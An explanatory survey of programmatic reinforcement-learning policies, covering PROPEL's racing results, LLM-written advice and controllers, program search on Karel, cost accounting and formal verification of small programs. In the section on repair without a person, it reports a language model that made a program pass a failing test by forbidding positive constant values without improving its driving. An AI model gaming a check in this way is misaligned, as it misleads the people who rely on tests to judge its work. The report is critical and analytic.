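A second result covers the update that PROPEL actually uses, which changes only the network. Its bound is O(λσ√(1/T + ε) + λ²L²), where L measures how abruptly the gradient of the cost can change. The bound is no guide to choosing λ, because it keeps shrinking as λ approaches 0, and at λ = 0 the program would never change.

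A third theorem concerns the number of practice runs. It assumes that programs have gradients and choose actions at random from a finite set, whereas the racing programs contain if-statements and set continuous values. The three theorems give some reason to expect the loop to work, but they don't guarantee that it will for the racing car.

### What PROPEL achieved on the track

Verma and colleagues tested PROPEL on five tracks in TORCS with 25 random seeds each. NDPS is a natural comparison because it amounts to PROPEL's first projection with no further rounds. The table gives the median lap time in seconds, with the share of seeds that crashed in brackets. An entry of "Crashed" means more than half the seeds crashed.

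| | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written controller | 313 (0%) | 323 (0%) | 244 (0%) | 340 (0%) | 403 (0%) |
| Network (DDPG) | 79 (24%) | 90 (28%) | 101 (40%) | crashed (68%) | crashed (92%) |
| NDPS, from that network | 108 (24%) | 127 (28%) | 163 (40%) | crashed (68%) | crashed (92%) |
| PROPEL, started from the network | 98 (12%) | 108 (8%) | 140 (48%) | crashed (68%) | crashed (92%) |
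| PROPEL, started from the controller | 94 (4%) | 119 (4%) | 147 (12%) | 125 (16%) | 257 (16%) |

The paper's main results are in the last row, where PROPEL starts from a simple hand-written PID controller. The appendix reports results without that controller. Comparing the two separates the loop's contribution from the person's much better than the cart-pole experiment does.

On the three easier tracks, PROPEL's extra rounds shorten the lap by 10 to 23 seconds compared with NDPS, even when both start from a neural policy, so the loop itself makes the program faster. On the two hardest tracks, PROPEL started from a network crashes exactly as often as the network does, and only the version started from a hand-written controller completes a lap. That controller is very slow, but it keeps the car on the road, which gives the network something to improve. The loop then makes the car up to three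 times as fast.

On Aalborg, 12 of the 25 seeds crash, so the median lap time of 140 seconds is that of the slowest car to finish. A typical successful program is probably faster.

PROPEL's programs were faster still when they were decision trees. On G-Track and E-Road, the trees had lap times of 78 and 79 seconds, slightly faster than the DDPG network. On two smaller tasks, PROPEL also closed most of the gap between the extracted programs and the network. In a version of mountain car with continuous actions, NDPS scored 67, PROPEL 96 and DDPG 97.

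The programs also generalized better to unfamiliar tracks. In 20 combinations of training track and unfamiliar track, the programs finished in ten and the networks in two. Eight of those combinations use networks trained on the two tracks that DDPG never mastered. In the other twelve, the programs finished in five and the networks in two.

The accelerator program that Verma and colleagues show has the same structure as the one NDPS found a year earlier. Its target engine speeds are 0.45 and 0.39, the band around the centre line is eleven times as wide, though still narrow, and the other constants differ a little. In this example at least, the loop seems to have tuned the program's constants without changing its structure.

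### Starting a network from imperfect advice

By 2026 a language model could write the first program, before there was a network. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (Kadkol and Wong, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote an "advice policy" in RLang, a small language for giving task knowledge to learning agents. The advice consists of conditions, such as "a key is directly ahead", and rules that use them to choose an action. The tasks come from MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds. In UnlockPickup, for example, the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door, put the key down and pick up a box in the next room, and it earns a reward only at the end.

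The learner is a DQN, a network that estimates Q(o, a), the future reward after taking action a given the observation o. It normally takes the action with the highest estimate. An ordinary warm start trains these estimates on successful episodes in which the advice was followed. This helped the network learn sooner on four tasks, most of all on the three that involve objects. But the network also learns to repeat mistakes in the advice, because its estimates are trained only on the actions that were advised.

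Kadkol and Wong therefore developed value warm-starting, which transfers the advice's sense of where to be but not its choice of actions:

1. The advice program runs for 200 episodes, and the record keeps the failures as well as the successes.
2. A network learns to copy the program's actions, using only the agent's own limited view. (The advice in this experiment can see the whole grid.)
3. The copy runs for another 200 episodes. For each observation, the method adds up the discounted reward that followed, and a second network V(o) learns to predict it.
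4. The DQN starts with Q(o, a) = V(o) for every action a.

At first the agent has no preference among its actions. But each update moves Q(o, a) towards r + γ max Q(o′, a′), which initially equals r + γV(o′), where o′ is the next observation. Suppose V is 0.5 when the agent holds the key at the closed door and 0.8 once the door is open. With γ = 0.99, the target is about 0.79 for opening the door and about 0.50 for turning in place. The agent can therefore learn to open the door even if the advice usually failed there.

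To test this, Kadkol and Wong took an advice program that solved UnlockPickup and damaged it by replacing one or two of its eight sub-skills at a time with random actions. With random actions at the door or at the key, the advice alone still scored about 0.88, because an agent standing in the right place soon picks the right action by chance. It scored 0.56 when the walk to the door was random and about 0.2 when the walk to the box was random.

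Networks with a value warm start reached about 0.9 within half a million steps when the damage was at the key or the door. When the advice couldn't find the box, the network took nearly the whole run to reach a similar level, but it ended far above its advice. With two damaged sub-skills, most networks did well after 1 to 1.5 million steps. The worst case, random walks to both the door and the box, levelled off at about 0.6. A DQN without advice stayed near zero throughout.

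By contrast, when the ordinary warm start used the same damaged programs, returns started high but fell almost to zero between 0.5 and 1 million steps. With one sub-skill damaged, they had recovered only to between 0.4 and 0.7 after 2 million steps. New updates destroyed the copied behaviour before the network had learned anything to replace it.

Both versions also follow the advice on some steps during training, up to a quarter of them at the start and far fewer later. Their advantage over an unaided DQN therefore comes from both a better start and better exploration, and the experiment on damaged advice doesn't separate the two effects. But because both versions explore in the same way, the experiment does show that value warm-starting beats ordinary warm-starting.

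Random actions are also a mild kind of fault. A program can instead be consistently wrong, for instance by trying the door before fetching the key. Kadkol and Wong wrote one such program by hand and used it for an ordinary warm start on UnlockPickup, where the network levelled off near 0.1. They did not try value warm-starting with it.

The researchers watched each advice program run and described its failures to the language model, which then revised the code. This is MORL's repair step, divided between a person and a model. The simplest task needed no corrections, and the longest needed about six.

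### Repair without a person

Several systems from 2026 also use a language model to find faults, though none of those described below runs the whole MORL loop. *Iterative Policy Structure Refinement through Semantic Rollout Analysis* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a method tested on a car-racing game and a door-opening task. The language model writes the policy as a program with adjustable constants and named intermediate values. A throttle rule, for example, might multiply a gain by the difference between a target speed and the present speed. The model supplies the rule, and the method fits the target and the gain to a demonstration. Gradient descent can adjust these constants directly, so the program doesn't have to be copied into an ordinary network first, which avoids any loss from copying.

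The model then writes tests of what the program should do, runs them on a record of the program's driving, and revises the code. In one 1,000-step run, the car was off the track for 74 steps and steered back towards the centre in only 11 of them, so the model added a term that strengthens the steering once the car crosses the edge.

| Average return in the car-racing game | First program | Refined program |
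|---|---|---|
| After imitating a human driver (who scored 871) | 767 | 882 |
| After about 400 practice runs | 657 | 901 |
| After about 2,000 practice runs | 901 | 907 |

The refined program needed a fifth as much practice as the first program to reach a return of 900. This is better evidence than the cart-pole experiment that repair speeds up learning, because the first program already drove reasonably well and the averages cover ten random seeds. But with enough practice the first program nearly caught up, so the repairs mainly saved time.

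Early training made the first program worse, lowering its score from 767 to 657, much as it had undone the copied behaviour in MiniGrid. Zhu and colleagues explain that the policy first has to unlearn constants that suited imitation. The refined program's score did not drop in this way.

The tests can mislead the model as well as help it. The first program was supposed to slow down when the wheels slipped, but the fitted constant had the wrong sign and raised the target speed. After two unsuccessful revisions of the formula, the model simply forbade positive values. The program then passed the test and behaved as its label described, but this did not show that it drove better. Zhu and colleagues also note that a model that writes its tests from the existing program can overlook faults that nothing in the program suggests. Tests are still much better than guesswork. When the model revised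 the program without seeing any results from its driving, the return collapsed.

Even with feedback, a revision can ruin a good policy. *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* (2026), which uses a language model as a critic, reports how often this happened in its experiments. On cart-pole, its method broke a near-optimal policy in 2.1 per cent of episodes, compared with 13.3 and 18.6 per cent for two alternatives. In one of its examples of a careful repair, the average return rose from 490.15 to 493.70 out of 500. But 19 of the 20 runs were already perfect before the edit, and the total gain across all 20 was 71 steps, which could easily be luck.

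*Kintsugi* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter procedure that rejects harmful edits. Its policy is a collection of typed rules, and a language model can only propose changes to them. A separate checker accepts a change if the new rules run, the target behaviour improves, and no protected behaviour gets worse. If success on the target stays the same, an improvement in another measure, such as fewer invalid actions, can count instead. One accepted rule tells a household agent to open a closed cabinet before putting something inside.

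On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the system started with no task rules and solved no games. Three rounds of editing added 13 rules and raised its success rate to 100 per cent. The rounds fixed 41, 18 and 75 games without breaking any that already worked. These add up to 134, the number of games in the final test, so the failures that guided the edits may have come from the same games. If so, the perfect score shows that the rules fit those games but doesn't show whether they would work on new ones.

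*When Aggregate Alignment Misleads* (2026) takes precautions against this problem. Its agent repairs a table of target actions, using a report that compares how often the current policy and a reference policy use each range of actions. The agent can't change the simulator, the reward or the evaluation, and the final check uses 5,000 episodes not used in the repair. However, such a report can miss errors because it doesn't compare the policies' actions in each state. If the reference policy for a cart-pole pushes left and right equally often, a policy that always pushes the opposite way can do so too, and their totals would match.

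It is even possible to leave out the program. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, had two language models write the weights of small networks directly. A model checker, which computes the exact probability that a policy meets a requirement, told them when to revise. The models still thought in rules, since the instructions showed them how to build a condition out of neurons. For a whole-number input x and a threshold c, for instance,

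relu(x − c + 1) − relu(x − c)

is 1 if x is at least c and 0 otherwise, where relu replaces negative numbers with zero.

In the main experiment, all 18 networks reached the best possible probability at the first attempt, so there was nothing to repair. The only informative case came from a harder requirement about fuel reserves. After the language model edited a network to match a set of optimal actions more closely, the network agreed with 98.4 per cent of them but no longer met the requirement. After one round of feedback from the model checker, it met the requirement again. MORL's imitation step carries the same risk, because a network can copy a repaired program almost perfectly and still lose the property the repair was meant to secure.

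## How much experience and computation does a program take?

Research groups count the cost of a program in different units. Verma and colleagues gave each racing search twelve hours, Kadkol and Wong counted environment steps, and others count candidate programs or language-model tokens. A search can look cheap in one unit and expensive in another, so it helps to keep five costs apart:

- oracle training, in environment steps (one step is one observation, one action and one reward);
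- oracle queries, meaning the states in which the search asks the network what it would do;
- program evaluations, in which a candidate program runs for one or more episodes;
- language-model calls, often counted in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes;
- build time, the hours from the start of the work to the finished program.

Only oracle training and program evaluations use up experience. An oracle query takes a single pass through the network, although the queried state usually comes from an episode that the program has just run. Tokens and hours cost money but don't use up experience. On a physical robot, where episodes are slow and can break things, a designer might use a million tokens to avoid running a thousand episodes. In a fast simulator, it may make sense to run more episodes to save tokens.

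### When does an oracle pay for itself?

Let N be the number of steps that train the oracle, k the number of episodes in one program evaluation, and L the number of steps in an episode. If extraction runs m programs in the environment, and a search without an oracle has to run m′ programs, then the experience they use is roughly

extraction: N + mkL

direct synthesis: m′kL.

The oracle keeps m small because NDPS can compare each template with the network's recorded actions. This takes computation but no driving, and only the closest program drives a lap. Without a network, there are no recorded actions, so every candidate has to run.

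The pendulum oracle described earlier took 5 million steps to train. If an episode lasts 200 steps and each evaluation uses ten episodes, a direct search could test 2,500 programs in the same number of steps. Training the oracle therefore saves experience only if a direct search would need to test more programs than that to find a good one. On the Aalborg race track, the search without an oracle found nothing before its time ran out, so skipping the network doesn't necessarily save experience or computation.

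When somebody has already trained the network for another purpose, extraction adds only mkL steps to the N already used. It may still require the fewest additional steps of any way to get a program, but evidence that programs save experience has to come from methods that never train the network.

### Programs that gradients can train

One such method makes the program itself trainable. An ordinary if-statement jumps from one branch to the other, so a small change to its constants usually has no effect on the action and gives gradient descent nothing to follow. A differentiable program blends the branches instead:

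action = p × (first branch) + (1 − p) × (second branch), where p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·s + b)).

Here w·s + b is a weighted sum of the readings plus a constant. If it equals 2, p is about 0.88, and branches that output 1 and −1 give a blended action of 0.76. Every weight now has a small, smooth effect on the action, so ordinary reinforcement learning can adjust the weights from reward alone. One training run produces the program, whereas extraction needs a training run and then a search.

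In *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024) describe a 2022 method by Qiu and Zhu that learns policies in a language of differentiable programs, and point out that these programs are identical to oblique decision trees. A blended tree is hard to read until someone turns the blends back into yes-or-no questions, and that step can have serious drawbacks, as happened with the soft tree for LunarLander.

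Loops are a bigger obstacle. A program with a while-loop has to store its position in the code, and moving one instruction into or out of the loop can change everything the agent does afterwards. Carvalho and colleagues write that languages with such loops are often full of discontinuities, so the search has to try whole programs and compare their returns.

### LEAPS: searching a learned map of programs

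Most of this work uses Karel, the robot language mentioned earlier. The robot can sense whether a wall is in front of it or to either side, and whether a marker is on its square. It can move, turn, and pick up or put down markers. A short program such as "while the way ahead is clear, move" can produce a sequence of actions of any length.

Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, wanted to find such programs using only the reward. Their system, LEAPS, first builds a map in which each point stands for a program and nearby points stand for programs that behave alike. They generated 50,000 random Karel programs and used 35,000 of them to train an encoder, which turns a program into a list of numbers, and a decoder, which turns the numbers back into a program. They trained the decoder both to reproduce the program's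 text and to match its actions. A third network learns to predict the program's actions from these numbers and the current state of the grid, which pushes programs with similar behaviour closer together on the map.

For a new task, LEAPS samples points on the map, decodes each into a program, runs the programs, and moves its sampling towards the points that received the most reward. The networks stay the same from task to task. They required half a million episodes before the first task, because each of the 50,000 programs was run ten times to supply examples of its behaviour. However, the same map can be used for every Karel task, whereas an oracle can usually be used for only one.

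The table gives average returns over five seeds, with a maximum of 1.

| Task | LEAPS | Network that sees the whole grid | Network with Karel's readings | VIPER tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| TopOff | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| CleanHouse | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.51 |

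Extraction was not worthwhile in this domain. VIPER needed a trained network first and still did worse than LEAPS on five of the six tasks, although the difference on FourCorner is small compared with the variation between seeds. Trivedi and colleagues give two reasons. The tree can't do much better than the network it imitates, and it can't loop, so it has no compact way to represent "repeat these four moves until you reach the marker". LEAPS did worse on Harvester, which needs a program longer and more complex than most of the random programs used to build the map.

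### Is the map necessary?

Carvalho and colleagues suspected that the map made the search no easier, and they tested it against a very simple hill climber that uses no oracle, map or training. The climber starts from a random program and makes 250 variants of it, each by removing one piece and regrowing that piece at random from the grammar. It runs all the variants. If one earns more reward than the current program, the climber moves to it and repeats. If none does, it starts again from a new random program.

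Every method had a budget of one million program evaluations. Hill climbing reached the maximum return on all six original Karel tasks. The next table shows results on four harder tasks. HPRL extends LEAPS by combining several programs, and CEBS is a stronger search that Carvalho and colleagues ran on the LEAPS map. The LEAPS and HPRL figures come from those systems' own papers.

| Task | LEAPS | HPRL | CEBS | Hill climbing on programs |
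|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| OneStroke | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Seeder | 0.51 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Snake | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.65 |

DoorKey gives half the reward for picking up a key and the other half for reaching a goal in the next room. All three searches on the map got no further than picking up the key. Carvalho and colleagues found a program on the map that scored 0.72 when they started the search close to a known good solution, so the map did contain better programs, but the search never reached them from a random start. In a separate test, they ran the same hill-climbing algorithm on the map and directly on programs, with 10,000 random starts. Searching directly on programs was always at least as likely to reach a given return as searching on the map, and often much more likely.

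Direct search also saves computing time. Producing one variant takes 0.0021 seconds when the search edits the program and 0.0293 seconds when it decodes a point on the map. Producing a million candidates would take about 35 minutes by editing and eight hours by decoding, not counting the time to run them.

Hill climbing still needs a lot of experience. Carvalho and colleagues average each program's return over 16 starting states, so one round of 250 variants takes 4,000 episodes, and using the full budget takes 16 million.

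### A language model picks the starting point

*Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) keeps the hill climber but replaces its random starting programs. Its method, LLM-GS, describes Karel and the task to GPT-4 in ordinary English. GPT-4 writes solutions in Python, which it handles far better than Karel's own language, and a converter translates them into that language. The hill climber then starts from the best of these programs.

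Because a good starting point may need only small changes, LLM-GS begins with few variants per round and increases the number as it uses up its budget. The number of variants is

k = 2^(5 + 6r),

where r rises from 0 to 1 over the run. The search therefore tries 32 variants per round at first, 256 when r is one half, and 2,048 at the end.

On DoorKey, LLM-GS converged after about 500,000 program evaluations, while the earlier methods had not converged after a million. It began at a return of about 0.5, the level at which the searches on the map got stuck. GPT-4's program already had separate parts for finding the key and the goal. Its navigation was poor, but the hill climber could fix that with local edits.

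The language model could not fully solve the tasks alone. Its best first attempts averaged 0.63 on DoorKey, 0.29 on CleanHouse and 0.09 on Snake. Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to revise its DoorKey programs for five rounds, using the programs' returns or a record of what they had done as feedback, but the programs stopped improving within two rounds.

Liu and colleagues run each program from 32 starting states, so the 500,000 evaluations in the DoorKey search took about 16 million episodes. Even at ten steps per episode, that would be 160 million steps, eight times what PPO gets in the longest Atari comparison below. LLM-GS is far more sample efficient than the other Karel searches, but these figures give no reason to think it is more efficient than ordinary reinforcement learning.

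### Language models that write the whole controller

By 2026, several groups had dropped the special-purpose language and asked a language model for a complete Python policy. The number of candidates fell from hundreds of thousands to dozens.

*When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill, 2026) introduces PromptPO. Gemini 3 Pro receives Python code that describes the observations, the actions and the reward, but not how the environment responds to an action. It writes a function that summarises an episode, for example by listing the lowest and highest values of some reading. Then it writes ten policies. All ten run in the environment, and the model receives the best one with its return and summary. It writes a few sentences about what went well or badly, and the next round begins.

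In 15 of 19 environments, PromptPO matched or beat the return of the best of several standard algorithms for that environment, and in 11 it was more than ten times as sample efficient. In a simulated pandemic, where the policy chooses the level of lockdown, PromptPO needed less than a sixtieth of PPO's experience. On insulin dosing and motorway merging, PromptPO also ended with higher returns than PPO reached within its budget.

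The count of 15 includes ties, and in two of them neither PromptPO nor reinforcement learning found a near-optimal policy. Both were on boards of a grid world called NoiseWorld. All five NoiseWorld boards must be among the 15, because all four losses came from MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which the policy sets the torque at each joint of a robot. Without the two boards where both methods failed, the score is 13 out of 17.

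*Code to Control* uses an even smaller loop for Atari games. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes a controller, the controller plays one episode, and the model revises it after seeing the episode and the score. This happens 20 times, and the method keeps the best controller. In Pong, an early version steered the paddle towards the ball's present position and kept arriving late. The revision aimed at where the ball was going:

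```
target = ball's vertical position + 5 × its vertical speed
if the paddle is more than 4 pixels above target: move down
if the paddle is more than 4 pixels below target: move up
otherwise: stay
```

The score on Pong rose from −8 to +18, out of a possible 21. Finding this program took seven model calls and 25,312 environment steps. PPO eventually scored higher, but it used 20 million steps, nearly 800 times as many. With 100,000 steps, PPO was behind on all six games.

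Revisions often made the controller worse. In 72 per cent of the 360 Atari episodes, the controller scored below the best one already found in that run. The method tolerates this because a bad revision uses only one episode and one call.

In *Program Distillation*, Zheng, Ren and He (2026) tested ten language models on 27 standard control tasks. The "teacher" is the language model, which suggests strategies, writes code, runs experiments and reads the results, rather than a trained policy to imitate. The researchers started each run from a weak program and tested the final one on a separate set of episodes. The best model, Claude Opus 5, reached an average score of 0.728 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.656 for PPO and 0.204 for the starting programs.

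Build time needs its own entry, as this result shows. The programs took 23.0 hours to produce, while the PPO networks took 5.1 hours. When Zheng and colleagues ran another model, GLM-5.3, five times on every task and kept the best programs, its score rose from 0.718 to 0.746, but build time rose from 38 hours to 400. They count candidates, tokens and hours, but not the environment steps the programs used, so their result covers final performance and computing time but not sample efficiency.

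| | Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill | *Code to Control*, Atari | Zheng and colleagues, best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle training and queries | none | none | none |
| Programs tried | 10 per round | 20 per game | 645 for 27 tasks |
| Language-model use | about 11 calls per round | 120 calls, 487,000 tokens for six games | 88 million tokens for 27 tasks |
| Build time | not given | not given | 23.0 hours |

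Much of that effort may be unnecessary. Across all ten models in the study by Zheng and colleagues, the first successful revision accounted for 69 per cent of a run's total gain on average. Someone with a limited budget could stop after the first big improvement and lose fairly little, though they couldn't be sure that the largest improvement had already come.

Once it exists, a program takes very little computation to run. The Atari controllers choose an action in 11 microseconds, compared with 77 microseconds for the PPO network and 1.3 seconds for a language model that picks each action itself. When Zheng and colleagues had GLM-5.3 balance the cart-pole directly for one episode, it kept the pole up for all 500 steps but took 9.4 hours and 3.3 million output tokens.

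### Are the comparisons fair?

PPO starts from random weights, while the language model has already been trained on a large share of what people have written, including a good deal about reinforcement-learning benchmarks. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill found one clear case of recall. On a standard maze task, Gemini reproduced the default maze from the public documentation, although it had no internet access, so they had to draw a new one. They acknowledge that the comparison is asymmetric. They wanted to find out how far pretraining can replace practice, and someone who can already use a language model has little reason to care how much training it took. But the pretraining does matter for predicting performance on new tasks. Pong and cart-pole have been programming exercises for years, so results on them may not carry over to an unfamiliar task such as controlling an unusual new factory machine.

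NoiseWorld is the best test of this objection. Its boards are random, and the model gets no explanation of the different kinds of square. Some are walls, some hold the agent in place with a certain probability, some send it back to the start, and some end the episode with a large penalty. On three of the five boards PromptPO matched a good reinforcement-learning policy with far less experience. It did so by writing programs that estimate how the squares behave and then run a textbook planning algorithm at every step. So the model needed no knowledge of the particular environment, but it did need to recognise a problem that a textbook method solves. (The resulting program is also less like a short readable rule than like a small planner.)

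The programs and PPO may also have received different inputs. The Atari controllers in *Code to Control* receive a list of objects with their positions, sizes and speeds. The Pong program is four lines long because other software has already found the ball and measured its speed. The paper doesn't state what PPO received. If it received raw images, as is common in Atari research, part of its 20 million steps went into learning to extract this information from them. A fair test would give both methods the same list of objects.

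Each score in that comparison is also the median, over three seeds, of the best episode's score. A best score overstates how well a policy usually does. If a policy's scores average 10 with a standard deviation of 4, the best of 20 episodes would be about 17.5. This doesn't necessarily favour the programs, because a PPO run of 20 million steps has many more episodes to pick from. But the Pong program's +18 is not an estimate of its score in the next game. Zheng and colleagues handle this better by choosing programs on one set of starting conditions and reporting scores on another.

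The study by Zheng and colleagues has a weak baseline. Its PPO networks had two hidden layers of 64 units, a single training seed and at most a million steps per task. The other algorithms it tested, SPO, RPO and A3C, had the same limits. It left out SAC and TD3, which reuse old experience and are common choices for simulated robots. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill included both, and their programs mostly lost on MuJoCo. In the Zheng study, the programs scored 0.633 on continuous control against PPO's 0.603, and I suspect that a stronger baseline would have reversed this small lead. The programs' lead is larger on the 11 tasks with discrete actions, at 0.864 against 0.733, and those tasks account for about three quarters of the overall difference.

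The choice of language model and harness, the software that lets a model run code and see the results, matters at least as much. Only five of the ten models beat PPO, and GLM-5.3 scored anywhere from 0.466 to 0.722 depending on the harness. The best of the ten models beat a single PPO run by 0.07, so this result is not strong evidence that programs beat networks in general.

The comparison also leaves out the experience used to tune PPO. For each NoiseWorld board, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill tried 81 combinations of PPO settings with three seeds each, for a total of 243 training runs. Someone with a new problem would need to do at least some of that tuning, while PromptPO has few settings to tune. If the tuning runs counted as experience, PPO would look much less sample-efficient.

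The evidence that programs save experience is good for tasks with discrete actions and readable inputs. Tenfold or hundredfold differences are too large to be due to the use of three seeds or a generous scoring rule, although unequal inputs might explain a good part of the Atari result. The evidence is much weaker for robots with continuous joint torques.

### Why constants need a numerical search

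A policy with two actions can tolerate imprecise constants. The cart-pole rule of Verma and colleagues pushes left if an expression is above zero, and doubling every number in the expression doesn't change the action, because the sign stays the same. In continuous control the output is the action, so doubling every constant doubles the torque, and a robot that ran well may fall over. The right values depend on masses, friction and timing, which a language model can't infer from the names of the sensors.

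In PromptPO, the language model chooses these constants. In the MuJoCo tasks, Gemini wrote proportional controllers, which set the torque in proportion to an error, and adjusted their constants between rounds based on the returns. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill conclude that the method struggles with fine-grained control. It did much better on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks where the policy sets how far the hand should move and other software computes the joint torques.

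For MuJoCo, *Code to Control* divides the work differently. The language model (here Claude Opus 4.8) writes only a list of 14 quantities that might be useful, such as the robot's forward speed, the tilt of its body, the combined angle of its back leg, or a wave that could set the rhythm of a stride. The action is then

a = Wφ(o, t), cut off at the largest torque the robot allows,

where φ(o, t) is the list of quantities for observation o at time t, and W is a table of weights. The running robot half-cheetah has six joints, so W contains 6 × 14 = 84 numbers. A method called augmented random search finds them. It makes a small random change to all the weights, runs the robot, tries the opposite change, and moves W towards whichever did better. It needs no gradient and no further calls to the language model.

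The resulting half-cheetah controller ran 213 metres in 1,000 steps and earned a return of 3,959. Two methods in which a language model writes a simulator and then plans with it had negative returns. This suggests that some of PromptPO's trouble on MuJoCo came from the constants in its programs rather than from the use of programs. The comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different language models and different kinds of controller, and nobody has yet tuned PromptPO's programs with a numerical search.

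High returns can also be misleading. The humanoid controller scored 473 even though the robot ended slightly behind its starting point, because the simulator rewards the robot for every step it stays upright.

A numerical search requires fewer model calls but takes many environment steps. A thousand trials of 1,000 steps each would use a million steps, as many as PPO had in the study by Zheng and colleagues. *Code to Control* does not claim to be sample-efficient on MuJoCo and gives no matched comparison.

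Separating constants from structure also helps when the environment changes. The same paper's controllers for Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird must fly through gaps between pipes, still worked without changes under stronger gravity or narrower gaps. They failed in five other cases, and refitting only the constants restored full survival in three. Refitting didn't work for reversed gravity, which requires a different rule because the bird has to flap in the opposite situations.

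### What the savings leave out

The language models in these studies wrote programs from task descriptions, without seeing a trained network. Such a program can replace a neural policy and may need only a tiny fraction of the experience, but it can't explain why a network that a company already runs behaves as it does.

In Pong, a four-line program scores almost as well as the 769-node tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted, and it is easy to read. But it uses only information about the ball and its own paddle, so nobody could have learned from it that some trained Pong policies partly follow the opponent's paddle.

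## What does a program add to safety?

The four-line Pong program scored 18 in its best episode, but it could still lose badly in the next game. Testing it on more episodes would reduce this doubt but not remove it. Formal verification can prove that a property holds for every input in a stated range, and such proofs are much easier to find for short programs. Bastani and colleagues extracted decision trees mainly to make verification easier.

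### Asking a solver for a counterexample

A verification query consists of bounds on the inputs and an action that the policy must not take within them. A solver searches for a counterexample, an input inside the bounds that leads to the forbidden action. For LunarLander, Kohler and colleagues ask whether the policy can ever push the lander downwards when it is close to the ground. If the solver returns "SAT" (satisfiable), such a state exists and the lander may crash. If it returns "UNSAT", it has ruled out the whole range of states, which amounts to a proof that the policy never does this within the bounds.

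The accelerator program for the TORCS racing car is small enough to check by hand. One might want it never to release the accelerator (an output below zero) while the engine runs at 0.30 or less, well short of the target of 0.40. The query is:

```
inputs:     track position between −1 and 1
            five engine-speed readings between 0 and 1,
            the latest at most 0.30
forbidden:  accelerator < 0
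```

The answer is SAT, because four readings of 0.29 followed by one of 0.30 give about −0.09, as calculated earlier. If consecutive readings can differ by at most 0.005, the first term of the formula is at least 3.97 × 0.10 = 0.397, the second is positive, and the third is at least −48.79 × 0.005 ≈ −0.244. The total is at least 0.15, so the answer becomes UNSAT. But this bound is an assumption about the engine, and the proof doesn't apply to an engine that changes speed faster.

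This was easy because the program has only two branches, each with a linear formula. A typical network has many more cases. Each hidden unit either passes its total on or outputs zero, and each combination of these outcomes across the units gives a different linear formula. The small cart-pole network has 16 units and therefore 65,536 combinations, though at most 2,517 can occur because it has only four inputs. Three layers of 600 units have 2¹⁸⁰⁰ combinations. Solvers can skip most of them, but the work can still grow exponentially. Rewriting the network as Python code would not help, since the code would have the same cases.

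### Proofs about the racing programs

Verma and colleagues proved two kinds of property for their TORCS programs. The first is smoothness. If the changes between the last six engine-speed readings add up to less than 0.006, the accelerator moves by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. Of that 0.49, the formula's third term can contribute about 0.29 and a switch between the two branches about 0.16. For a steering program, the same limit on changes in track position keeps the change in steering below 0.11. They also measured smooth steering in races, but the proven bound holds only while the car's position changes smoothly too.

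The second property bounds the program's actions for all sensor readings in their normal range. The accelerator output lies between −54.53 and 53.03, and the steering output between −101.08 and 101.08. The simulator clips actions to a much narrower range, so Verma and colleagues call the bounds "not very useful" there, but they suggest that such bounds could be critical in other environments.

They did not expect to get similar proofs for the network. Reluplex, a leading network verifier at the time, had been tested on networks at most 300 units wide, half the width of their network.

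### The fault in a perfect Pong player

Bastani and colleagues verified trees for several tasks:

| Task | Property | Tree | Time | Model of the environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy Pong | never misses the ball | 31 nodes | under 5 s | exact |
| Cart-pole, moving right | pole stays up for ten steps | 3 nodes | 1.5 s | linear approximation |
| Cart-pole | pole and cart settle to rest | 3 nodes | 3.9 s | polynomial approximation |
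| Atari Pong | small input changes don't alter the action | 769 nodes | under 2.9 s per state | none |

Toy Pong has one paddle at the bottom of the screen and walls on the other three sides. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves at least one unit up or down per step, so a ball that starts in the upper half should return there within 40 steps. If the tree always returns the ball in that time, the same argument applies to the next 40 steps, and so on forever, so the solver only has to consider 40 steps.

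The tree had played perfectly in tests, but the solver found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues found two repairs. They could add one question at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in that region, or they could make the paddle one unit longer. After either change, the solver proved that the tree never loses. (The longer paddle makes the game easier without changing the policy.)

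Extraction had introduced this fault. The original network didn't have it, but Bastani and colleagues note that they had no way of knowing whether the network had other faults.

The cart-pole stability proof uses a Lyapunov function, which works like a measure of energy. It is zero when the system is at rest, positive everywhere else, and falls at every moment, so the system must settle. The proof covers every starting state whose four readings are all within 0.03 of zero. The region is small, but a method that checked states one by one had covered only a 10⁻¹⁵ fraction of it after more than ten minutes.

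For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues had no model of how the game responds, so they could not prove that the tree wins. They instead checked robustness, meaning how far a state can change before the policy chooses a different action, because this depends only on the policy. They tested the tree and a neural policy on the same five states. For the neural policy, Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. Its distances were accurate only to within 0.1, compared with 0.00001 for the tree method.

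### Safe actions and safe episodes

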